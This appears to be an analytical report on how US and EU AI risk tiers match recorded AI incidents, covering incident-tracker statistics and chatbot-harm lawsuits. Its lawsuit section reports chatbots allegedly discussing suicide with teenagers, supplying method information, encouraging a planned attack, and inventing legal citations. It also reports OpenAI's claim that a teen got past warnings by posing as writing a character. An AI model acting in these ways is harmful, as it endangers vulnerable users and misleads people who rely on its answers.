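In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which created a single "high-impact" category for the federal government's own uses of AI. This replaced the previous administration's system of several risk levels, according to the consulting firm ML Strategies (2025).

Under OMB's definition, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on any of the following:

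- privacy, or civil rights and liberties
- the chance to get schooling, a home, insurance, a loan, a job or a place in some other programme
- access to critical government services
- people's health and safety
- public safety or critical infrastructure
- strategic assets, including classified information

As under the EU AI Act, adding a human reviewer does not take a use out of the class.

OMB also lists 15 purposes that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, moving robots or vehicles that could seriously injure someone, forecasting crime, assessing visa applicants, deciding on benefits and hiring federal staff. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing why the use does not meet the definition. The agency must then publish a summary of its reasons.

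For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must also offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. They had until April 2026 to document their compliance, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Small pilots and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

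Most agencies also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. These inventories count systems by class, which incident databases do not. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 of them, or about 12%, as high-impact. Agencies judged another 110 not to be high-impact, although OMB's list presumed they were.

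High-impact uses make up 12% of federal AI uses, so their concentration (their share of incidents divided by their share of uses) would have to be above about 4 for them to account for most incidents. It would be about 8 if they accounted for all of them. An analyst could calculate the actual figure by matching incidents to the inventory.

The 12% figure is not very reliable, however. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* reports that only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were deployed or in a pilot, and the high-impact share among those could be quite different. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the high-impact uses, almost half. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, found that agencies vary substantially in how many uses they disclose as high-impact. Some of that variation must reflect what the agencies do, since a hospital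 system makes more dangerous decisions than a statistics office, but some may reflect how strictly they apply the definition.

Reporting habits also affect the total. NASA's count rose by about 2,260% in a year, to 425. Government Executive puts the government-wide total for 2024 at 1,757, while ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts it at roughly 2,133. ExecutiveGov also reports that OMB introduced a separate category in 2025 for widely used commercial AI tools, so that agencies could focus on more specialised uses. General chatbots are therefore probably harder to count than specialised systems.

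### "Consequential decisions" in Colorado

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI. Lawmakers modelled it on the EU's risk tiers but defined risk more narrowly, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law regulated "high-risk" systems that were a substantial factor in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing and medical care.

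Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect. The start date had already moved from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

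The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the "high-risk" class but keeps the idea of a consequential decision. Such a decision affects whether, or on what terms, a person can get education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. The law covers software if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome.

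The new law's duties are lighter. The 2024 law would have required risk-management programmes, but the new one concentrates on transparency, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. A company must tell people that it uses such software, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

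A general chatbot falls outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy prohibits using its output for them. The European Commission would accept similar exclusions under paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines.

A second exclusion covers the homework chatbot. The Colorado General Assembly names "classroom personalization" as an example of "low-stakes or routine" activity that does not count as a consequential decision. The exclusion no longer applies if the output materially influences access to an educational opportunity, such as when a school uses it to select pupils for an advanced class. Like the EU AI Act, the Colorado law protects the pupil from an unfair decision by the school but does not address what the chatbot tells the pupil.

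### What all three lists leave out

The table compares Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, with the two American lists.

| Use | Annex III | M-25-21 | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes | Yes, for federal jobs | Yes |
| Lending to individuals | Yes | Yes, for federal loans | Yes |
| Access to education | Yes | In the definition, but not presumed | Yes |
| Police risk assessments of people | Yes | Yes | No |
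| Safety of critical infrastructure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limiting the reach of lawful speech | No | Yes | No |
| Homework help and companionship | No | No | No |
| Personal advice from a general chatbot | No | No | No |
| Scams that impersonate someone | No | No | No |

The lists agree most closely on decisions that an institution makes about a person. Annex III and M-25-21 add uses that could cause physical danger. None of the three lists covers harm that comes from a conversation with a chatbot. If a pupil follows a chatbot's bad advice, no school, bank or agency has made a decision about them. OMB's definition depends on what an agency does, so even a government chatbot that gave dangerous health advice might not meet it if the agency took no action based on that advice.

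Fraud and deepfakes, including sexual deepfakes, are missing from all three lists for a similar reason. A criminal who clones a voice to steal money is not deciding whether the victim qualifies for a service. The EU now prohibits some systems that make sexual deepfakes, but under a different part of the Act.

These omissions partly reflect the rules' scope. OMB can regulate only the government's own use of AI, and Colorado's lawmakers were targeting automated decisions. Fraud is also illegal whether or not it involves AI. But an analyst who used any of these lists to measure coverage would have to count such incidents as misses, however severe. The NIST profile lists self-harm, emotional entanglement, abusive imagery and disinformation as risks, but it is voluntary.

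## What share of recorded incidents falls outside the strict tiers?

About 69% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) fall outside the strict tiers, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker. Another 5% are in the prohibited class and 26% in the high-risk class. A language model assigns these labels, and models agree with human experts less on the tier than on any other label. The 69% figure is therefore rough, but the labelling errors would have to be very large for most recorded incidents to belong in the strict tiers.

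### How the tracker assigns a tier

The tracker covers about 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page. Simon Mylius developed the tracker as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the company Arcola AI now runs it.

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes sending two requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for each incident. In the first, the model summarises the incident from the reports the AIID has collected, lists the harms, and labels the cause and type of risk. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm using only a structured list of the harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports led to misclassifications.

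The tool also assigns each incident to one of the EU AI Act's four classes. It stores a short justification for every label, which researchers can look up.

The tier is hypothetical for most records because the AIID includes incidents from around the world, many of which predate the Act. The model assigns each system the tier it would have if the Act applied to it.

### Why coverage fell from 38% to 31%

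An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page classified 3% of incidents as prohibited and 35% as high-risk, for a coverage of 38%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative does not explain the change, but its other figures help narrow down the causes. On the earlier page, the 426 incidents caused by "malicious actors" made up 35% of the database, so the total was about 1,217. Applying the percentages to the two totals gives approximate counts.

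| | Earlier page | Current page |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 1,217 | 1,600 |
| Prohibited | 37 (3%) | 80 (5%) |
| High-risk | 426 (35%) | 416 (26%) |
| Lower tiers | 755 (62%) | 1,104 (69%) |

The database grew by almost 400 incidents, while the number of high-risk incidents stayed about the same. The lower tiers account for roughly nine-tenths of that growth.

One likely cause is the growing amount of fraud in the database. On the earlier page, malicious actors caused 57% of 2025 incidents, compared with 35% of all incidents. Most incidents in that category were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, which mostly involve lower-tier systems.

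But fraud probably does not explain all of it. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses a copy of the tracker's data from 10 June 2026, which contained 1,498 incidents, 567 of them caused by malicious actors. About half of the roughly 280 incidents added since the earlier page therefore belonged to other categories, such as system failures, discrimination and misinformation. It would be odd if almost none of those involved a high-risk system.

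Relabelling is a plausible second cause. In June 2026 the MIT team announced that it would relabel the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions. If the current percentages come from that work, some older incidents have probably moved out of the high-risk class. The fall from 38% to 31% would then partly reflect a change in how the tracker applies the law, and should not be read as a trend in harm.

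### How reliable the labels are

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test that preceded the relabelling plan. Two expert reviewers independently labelled 10 incidents, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final label for each. The team compared eight language models' labels with the reviewers' final labels.

It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Before their discussion, the two experts scored 0.56 with each other on the EU tier, which counts as moderate agreement. Four of the eight models scored below zero, or worse than chance, against the experts' final labels.

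The team then asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' reasoning and suggest clarifications to the instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the level of agreement between the two experts. This is encouraging, but the team tested the clarifications on the same incidents it used to develop them. With only 10 incidents, changing one label also moves the rate of exact matches by 10 percentage points. The team acknowledges both problems and plans a larger study with separate test incidents.

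Across all the models and instructions, 43% of the errors put an incident in too high a tier and 57% put it in too low a tier. That looks fairly balanced, but balanced errors can still distort coverage. Suppose the true coverage is $c$. The model correctly places a share $h$ of strict-tier incidents in the strict tiers, and wrongly places a share $f$ of lower-tier incidents there. The measured coverage is then:

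$$0.31 = h\,c + f\,(1 - c) \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{0.31 - f}{h - f}$$

The MIT team has not published $h$ or $f$, so the values below are invented to show how much they matter.

| Strict-tier incidents labelled correctly ($h$) | Lower-tier incidents labelled strict ($f$) | True coverage ($c$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 31% |
| 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% | 18% |
| 60% | 10% | 42% |
| 50% | 10% | 53% |

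Lower-tier incidents outnumber strict-tier ones, so equal error rates in both directions make measured coverage too high. If the model labels 80% of each group correctly, as in the third row, true coverage is only 18%. The strict tiers would hold a majority only if the model missed about half of the incidents that belong there and rarely made the opposite mistake. This is possible, but the model's errors in the test were roughly balanced, so there is no particular reason to expect it.

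### RiskNet, a much larger dataset

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) present a second dataset that labels incidents by EU tier. They searched 683 million source records, mostly news articles, for AI-related harm and kept 264,776 reports of concrete events. They then used software to group reports of the same event, which produced 54,386 clusters.

Each cluster is supposed to represent one incident, but the software tends to split incidents across multiple clusters. In a test with 351 known incidents, it produced 476 clusters, or 1.36 per incident. Zhang and colleagues accepted this because letting the software chain reports together more freely put more than 260,000 of them into a single cluster.

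Two experts labelled each of the 2,285 incidents used to train and test a labelling model. A language model suggested labels, and a third expert settled disagreements. The first two experts' Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is substantial agreement, but it covers all the labels together, so agreement on the tier could be considerably lower. Seeing the suggested labels may also have pulled the experts toward the same answers.

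The model they used to label the full dataset was much less reliable on the tier than on most other labels:

| Label | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| EU risk tier | 54% | 0.40 |
| Human or AI as the cause | 80% | 0.53 |
| Intentional or unintentional | 78% | 0.54 |
| Before or after deployment | 94% | 0.34 |

The 94% for timing is misleading because almost all incidents happen after deployment, so a model could score above 90% by always giving that answer. The F1 score, which drops when a model does poorly on the rarer classes, is lower for timing than for the tier. Cause and intent are fairer comparisons, and the tier is clearly harder to classify than either.

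At 54% accuracy, the model misclassifies 46% of the incidents, but some of those errors may only confuse "limited" with "minimal" risk and so not cross the line between strict and lower tiers. Zhang and colleagues don't report which classes the model confuses or how often, and they present the tier shares for the full dataset only as a chart. The model is too inaccurate for those shares to be a useful check on the MIT figure.

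RiskNet is more useful for showing how the mix of incidents can vary with the source. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up about 12% of its incidents, compared with 27% (329 of about 1,217) on the earlier MIT page. About two-thirds of RiskNet's event reports come from a commercial collection of Chinese news, whereas the AIID relies on contributors' submissions. The share of incidents that the strict tiers cover may therefore differ between datasets too.

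### Why the tier is harder to label than the cause

News stories usually report who did something and whether they meant to, but seldom what use the provider intended for the system. The experts in the MIT test had to work from the incident reports alone. Their agreement therefore shows that two readers of the same reports drew similar conclusions, but a lawyer with the product's documentation might have reached different ones.

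Models do much better when the description contains the relevant facts. The *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* consists of 339 written scenarios that specify details such as the intended use, system type and input data. A system that looked up the relevant legal text reached F1 scores of 0.87 on prohibited scenarios and 0.85 on high-risk ones. A language model wrote the scenarios to fit the Act's categories, so they are unusually clear-cut. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the difficulty in classifying real incidents comes from missing information.

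The law's criteria add to the difficulty because they are often abstract and need further evaluation in each case, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out. A system can also have both high-risk and transparency duties, but the MIT tracker and RiskNet each allow only one tier per incident.

Neither dataset has a label for systems outside the Act. Schnitzer and colleagues had to add an "out of scope" category to their questionnaire. Without that category, the model has to assign a military drone to one of the four tiers. RiskNet's second most common type of incident, at 18%, combines cyberattacks with the development or use of weapons, so there could be many such cases.

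Labels can also become outdated when the law changes. The new ban on sexual deepfake systems and the revised meaning of "safety component" can change the tier of past incidents. Anyone publishing a coverage figure should therefore state which version of the Act the labeller used.

### Does coverage rise for grave harm?

The tracker rates each type of harm from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Users can filter its interactive charts to show only severe or catastrophic incidents and split them by EU tier, but the MIT team's written findings do not include the result. It is therefore unclear from those findings whether the strict tiers cover a larger share of these incidents than of incidents overall.

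The strict tiers hold 31% of all incidents, but this tells us little about their share of severe incidents. If 10% of all incidents are severe, those could all involve strict-tier systems or all involve lower-tier ones.

The strict tiers may cover many of the serious incidents, because the high-risk class includes products such as medical devices and vehicles, whose failures can kill people. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that over five years malicious actors have caused a growing share of the incidents with moderate or severe harm of several kinds. Malicious use mostly involves lower-tier systems, so the strict tiers may now cover a smaller share of these incidents than before.

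Anyone with the June 2026 data could calculate the share of incidents outside the strict tiers, because the data include both tiers and severity ratings. Giudici and colleagues used the severity ratings, but not the tiers, to compare types of harm. They found that the ratings for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democratic harm had the most uneven distributions.

Uncertainty in the severity ratings could affect the calculation. The two experts in the MIT test agreed even less on severity (0.31) than on the tier. Mylius estimated from spot checks that the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points.

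Errors like these matter more when severe incidents are rare. For example, if 100 of the 1,600 incidents were truly severe, 60 of those might involve strict-tier systems. The model might correctly label 80 of the 100 as severe but also mislabel 5% of the other 1,500, adding 75 milder incidents. Almost half of the "severe" group would then be milder incidents. Measured coverage of severe harm would be about 45% instead of the true 60%, because the milder incidents bring it closer to the overall average.

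### Are strict-tier systems overrepresented?

With coverage at 31%, concentration is above 1 if strict-tier systems make up less than 31% of all systems.

Nobody has counted all deployed systems, so the share can only be estimated. A range of 5% to 15% is often attributed to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the first draft of the Act. That document predates the final list of high-risk uses and the spread of general chatbots, so the range is best treated as an assumption.

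People disputed from the beginning what share of AI systems the Act would count as high-risk, because the cost of the law depended on it. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) quotes Ben Mueller, who wrote a critical study of the Act's costs, as saying that the debate rested on this share. According to Tech Monitor, a Commission official replied that Mueller's study overestimated how many systems would face strict duties.

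A count of real systems gives a much higher share. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) contains 641 AI systems that researchers classified by hand in 2023. Almost 3 in 10 were high-risk, and about 1 in 10 were too unclear to classify.

The table divides the current and earlier MIT coverage figures by each of these shares, with "almost 3 in 10" taken as 29%.

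| Assumed strict-tier share of systems | Concentration at 31% coverage | Concentration at 38% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (low end of the 2021 range) | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| 15% (high end of the 2021 range) | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 29% (appliedAI) | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 39% (appliedAI, all unclear cases counted as high-risk) | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Strict-tier systems appear in incidents two to six times as often as the average system if we use the 2021 range, but about as often if we use the appliedAI count. The choice of denominator therefore affects this comparison much more than the change in the MIT figures does.

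The 2021 range and the 29% describe high-risk systems only, while the coverage figures also include prohibited systems. Without incidents involving prohibited systems, coverage is 26%, and concentration ranges from 5.2 using the low end of the 2021 range to 0.9 using the appliedAI count.

The appliedAI share is probably too high for this purpose. The researchers classified the systems before lawmakers added the Article 6(3) exemptions. The systems come mainly from industry, with a strong bias toward Germany, according to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* page. A list of business software contains few consumer apps that generate images, voices and conversation. Adding them would increase the number of lower-tier systems, which would reduce the strict-tier share and raise concentration.

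Removing incidents that have little to do with business software also reduces the mismatch. Malicious actors caused 38% of the incidents in the June 2026 data. If all of those involved lower-tier systems, removing them would raise coverage from 31% to about 50%, and concentration calculated with the appliedAI share would be about 1.7. These are upper limits, since some malicious incidents must involve strict-tier systems. The result still suggests that the tiers fit ordinary business software better than the overall figures imply.

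Together, these estimates make it likely that concentration is above 1, but they can't show how far above. They are also based on the number of systems rather than how much people use them. Measured by use, the strict tiers would probably have a far smaller share than any figure in the table and a far higher concentration.

Researchers can make rough estimates of use for narrow types of incident. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, assumed that their exposure estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 and their harm estimates by a factor of 2. Their method then gave a weight of 59% to the "mitigating" trend and 10% to the "escalating" one, and left 32% unclassifiable. A single concentration figure for all AI would require such estimates for thousands of uses.

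### Harm that never enters the records

Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AIID, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. The companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to companies' financial filings.

Underreporting affects coverage if it differs between tiers, and there is good reason to think it does. A fake video of a celebrity selling an investment scheme has to be public to work, so journalists can find it easily. A job applicant whom a scoring system rejects unfairly sees only the rejection. Discovering the discrimination requires comparing many applicants' scores, which usually only the employer or the provider has.

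*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), a study of 499 incidents from the AIID and a similar repository, describes a related gap. Both repositories define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over time without such an event are unlikely to appear in either. Unfair scoring often causes this kind of harm, because each decision looks unremarkable and the harm is visible only when the decisions are viewed together.

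The size of the gap needed to overturn the result is easy to work out. Suppose a lower-tier incident is $k$ times as likely to enter the database as a strict-tier one. True coverage is then:

$$\frac{31k}{31k + 69}$$

If lower-tier incidents are $k$ times as likely to be recorded as strict-tier ones, the strict tiers hold 31% of harmful events when $k$ is 1, 50% when it is about 2.2, and 69% when it is 5. A value of 2.2 is entirely believable, because discrimination by a scoring system can be very hard to detect.

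But many lower-tier harms also stay hidden. Victims of fraud may be too embarrassed to report it, and a damaging conversation with a chatbot is normally private. If these harms are harder to find than discrimination, $k$ is below 1 and true coverage is lower than 31%. No available data show which are harder to find, so the 69% is a much better measure of recorded incidents than of actual harm.

### Repeated events

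Missing fraud cases lower the share of incidents outside the strict tiers, but duplicates raise it by inflating the count of lower-tier incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that impersonation for profit was the largest and most repetitive theme among new incidents between November 2025 and January 2026. The editors often give similar advertisements separate records. A later roundup by the AI Incident Database (2026) lists a fake video promoting a "miracle" cream in Albania, another promoting a blood-pressure product in Kosovo, and four separate records for Croatia.

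These may be distinct events with different victims, so separate records are defensible. If fraud makes up the same proportion of malicious incidents as on the earlier MIT page, it accounts for about 29% of the June 2026 data. Removing all of it would be an extreme correction and, assuming every case is in the lower tiers, would raise coverage from 31% to about 44%. Most of the remaining incidents would still fall outside the strict tiers, so duplicates alone cannot explain the result, although duplicates and hidden discrimination together could.

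### Harm that other laws already prevent

The AI Act's duties for Annex III uses do not apply yet, so they cannot explain a low incident count in the high-risk class, but older laws could. Employers and banks, for example, have had to follow discrimination law for years, and their systems might cause more incidents without it.

The Act's first prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents involving prohibited systems had risen every year since 2022 and reached 4% in 2025. This is weak evidence against the bans, because the tracker includes incidents from countries where they do not apply, and the share can rise even while enforcement improves in Europe. A fairer test would compare only EU incidents before and after February 2025, but the whole database contains only a few dozen prohibited cases, so the samples would be very small.

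## Have chatbots caused serious harm in uses that count as low-stakes?

Several people have died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots that companies offered for entertainment or general help. The EU AI Act would normally put those products in the lower tiers. It is much less clear whether the chatbots caused the deaths. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of US court records published by an app maker.

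### The Character.AI lawsuits

Character.AI is an app for chatting with "characters", most of them created by other users. The characters include celebrities and cartoon figures, and some present themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers in Character.AI* (2026).

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the app was a defective product and caused his death. *Deaths linked to chatbots* (Fraser, 2024) describes chat transcripts in the lawsuit that show intimate and often sexual conversations between the boy and one character, which also discussed suicide with him.

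The company admitted no fault in its public statements. It told CNN that it took users' safety very seriously and had added safety measures over the previous six months. In court, the defendants mainly argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred all the claims, and that an app is not a product under product liability law.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed to discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. Moen calls this the only substantive ruling in any of the chatbot-harm cases. Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output is speech. She also accepted that the app is a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age verification, rather than the ideas expressed in it. She did not decide whether the allegations were true.

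No court will now decide that in Garcia's case. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and Garcia dismissed the suit for good on 15 October. The settlement terms are not on the public docket. Three other families' suits against the company also ended in October. The company had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and is looking for a buyer, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

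### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, according to the lawsuit his parents filed in August 2025. By November he was telling it about suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages but the company did nothing.

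OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chat history shows it was "not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). In its court filing, OpenAI said that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The company also argued that he broke its terms of use and got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as inventing a character.

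That last argument implies that a teenager could get past the warnings. Both sides rely on the same chat logs, so they disagree more about how the conversations affected him than about what the logs contain.

The case is still open. It appears in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which coordinates the ChatGPT product liability cases before one judge. In August 2026 that judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He does not appear to have ruled on the merits or set a trial date.

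Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They mainly claim that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state that argues deception may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so the states could win without resolving the question in Raine.

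### The Belgian case

The evidence is weakest for the earliest death. In 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after discussing his fears about climate change with a bot on Chai, a companion app. The bot urged him to join it "in paradise", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*. Chai told the media it was "working our hardest to minimise harm", which is not an admission that the bot caused the death. These are second-hand accounts of press reports, and no court has tested them because there seems to have been no lawsuit.

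In a related case, a British court sentenced a 21-year-old man to nine years in prison for breaking into Windsor Castle intending to kill the queen after a chatbot on the app Replika encouraged him.

### Where each product leaves the high-risk class

Applying the Act's tiers to these three deaths is hypothetical. The Belgian man and Garcia's son died before any part of the Act applied, and Raine died in California two months after the first bans took effect in Europe.

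In *Deathly Chatbots Under the AI Act*, Saar applies the Act's rules to Character.AI. The chatbot is not high-risk as a product, because the company offered entertainment and not, for instance, a medical device. It is not high-risk by use either, because Annex III's list of high-risk uses does not include entertainment or companionship. The remaining duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Chai's app is also not high-risk, because Annex III does not list its use.

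ChatGPT comes slightly closer to being high-risk, because Annex III includes education. But that entry covers tools that affect admission, grades or similar decisions, and answering a pupil's private questions about homework does not affect these. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines could still make ChatGPT high-risk, but OpenAI could avoid that by excluding the listed uses, which would not change how ChatGPT talks to distressed teenagers.

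The table adds two further uses, which come up again below.

| Use | Nearest high-risk rule | Why it does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a character on Character.AI or Chai | Medical devices (Annex I) | The provider offers entertainment, not treatment |
| Homework help and personal advice from ChatGPT | Education (Annex III) | The answers do not decide grades or admission |
| A lawyer's legal research | Justice (Annex III) | The entry covers tools for judges, not for lawyers |
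| Answers about when and where to vote | Democratic processes (Annex III) | The provider does not intend to influence votes |

The transparency duty would probably have done little in these cases, because telling users that they are talking to a machine, even repeatedly, does not restrict what the chatbot says. Fraser argues that people attribute human traits to anything that converses with them, even when they know it is a machine. The Commission partly accepts this in its transparency guidelines, where it says that one notice at the start of a chat may not be enough for users who are in distress or becoming attached, and that the provider may have to keep reminding them.

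### Could these chatbots be prohibited instead?

A companion app that isn't classed as high-risk could still be prohibited under Article 5, which bans harmfully exploiting people's age, disability or social situation.

Saar doubts that Character.AI clearly falls under this ban, because nobody designed it to exploit anyone. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an explanatory site run by the Future of Life Institute, the provider need not have intended the result, and the wording of the ban supports this reading. Saar's better argument is that the danger may build up over months in response to what the user types, so neither the company nor a regulator could have seen it when the product went on sale.

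It is also unclear what counts as exploiting someone. The Commission's example is a therapeutic chatbot for people with mental disabilities that influences them to buy expensive medical products or behave in harmful ways. That chatbot pushes users toward something new. The ban is harder to apply to a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a user who is already suicidal, although the result may be worse.

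The share of incidents that the strict tiers cover depends partly on how regulators interpret Article 5. If an authority decided that an app like Character.AI was exploiting minors, the related incidents would move from the lower tiers to the prohibited class, and that share would rise even if the list of high-risk uses stayed the same. An analyst who classifies these deaths today has to guess what a regulator would decide.

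### When a wellbeing bot becomes a medical device

A therapy chatbot can reach the high-risk class by the product route only if its provider intends it for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Manufacturers can usually certify devices in the lowest class themselves, so some therapy software could be a medical device and still not be high-risk.

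EU guidance treats software meant to "assess, monitor, and manage depression" as a medical device, but not software for "life-style and well-being purposes", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. An app advertised as a treatment for depression may therefore be high-risk, while one advertised as a friendly daily chat to lift your mood is in the lower tiers. Both could use the same model and mood questionnaires and attract the same depressed users.

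Regulators look at advertisements as well as instructions, so a disclaimer in the small print will not help a company whose marketing promises treatment. According to Fraser, some companion apps have been marketed to people who are lonely or have a mental illness, which comes close to promising treatment. But the rule gives companies a reason to say less about depression, even if they know that many of their users are depressed.

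A Character.AI character that introduces itself as a psychologist sounds like it is making a medical claim, but if another user wrote the character, the company may never have stated a medical purpose.

A general chatbot can also do medical work without becoming a medical device. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. In the EU, software that calculated the same schedule for a doctor could well be a regulated medical device, but general-purpose software is not one, even when somebody uses it in healthcare. A product can legally have a medical purpose alongside other purposes, so a chatbot could count as a medical device if its provider advertised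 it for advice on medication.

### Invented citations in court filings

Chatbots sometimes make up legal cases, and lawyers have cited them in court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued an airline over a knee injury from a serving cart, and his lawyers submitted precedents that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined the lawyers $5,000. The judge also dismissed the suit because it was filed too late, so the invented cases were not the reason the client lost.

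The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material in filings. It passed 500 cases in late 2025 and is cumulative, so the current total is higher. It includes only cases in which somebody noticed the fabrication.

Annex III covers AI that helps a judicial authority research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The same research tool can therefore be high-risk in a judge's office and in the lower tiers at a law firm. The tiers differ because a judge's mistake can decide a case, while the other side and the judge can both check what a lawyer files. But checking takes effort, and it works less well when the opponent has no lawyer.

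These cases also show that incident counts depend heavily on what editors choose to include. The MIT tracker covers about 1,600 incidents, 31% of them in the strict tiers. If the AI Incident Database added a separate record for each of 500 court filings, and none were already there, that share would fall to about 24%. The tiers would look noticeably worse because of errors that mostly waste time and money and cause embarrassment.

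### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong deadline or polling place could stop that person from voting. Annex III lists systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, so a tool that sends voters persuasive messages could be high-risk even if the messages are accurate. The provider of a general chatbot does not intend its mistakes to have either effect, so the chatbot stays in the lower tiers.

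A wrong answer does not always lead to a lost vote, though. Some people check the answer elsewhere, some would not have voted anyway, and an outdated answer may be harmless if the rule it describes has barely changed. Counting a chatbot's wrong answers would therefore show how reliable it is on this subject, but not how many people it had harmed.

### Why a small rate can outweigh a high one

The number of people harmed by a product is roughly its number of users times the rate of harm per user. Here is an invented comparison between a general chatbot and a specialised tool in the high-risk class.

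| | General chatbot | High-risk tool |
|---|---|---|
| People affected by its use each year | 1,000,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Chance of serious harm per person | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| People seriously harmed | 100 | 50 |

The specialised tool is a thousand times as dangerous to each person, yet the chatbot harms twice as many people. In general, the product with $n_1$ users and harm rate $r_1$ does more harm than the product with $n_2$ users and rate $r_2$ whenever:

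$$\frac{r_1}{r_2} > \frac{n_2}{n_1}$$

With these numbers of users, the chatbot does more harm unless it is at least 2,000 times as safe per person. A list of dangerous uses reflects the risk per person, $r$, fairly well but leaves out the number of users, $n$. Leaving out $n$ is reasonable when products have similar numbers of users, but seriously misleading when one of them has a billion.

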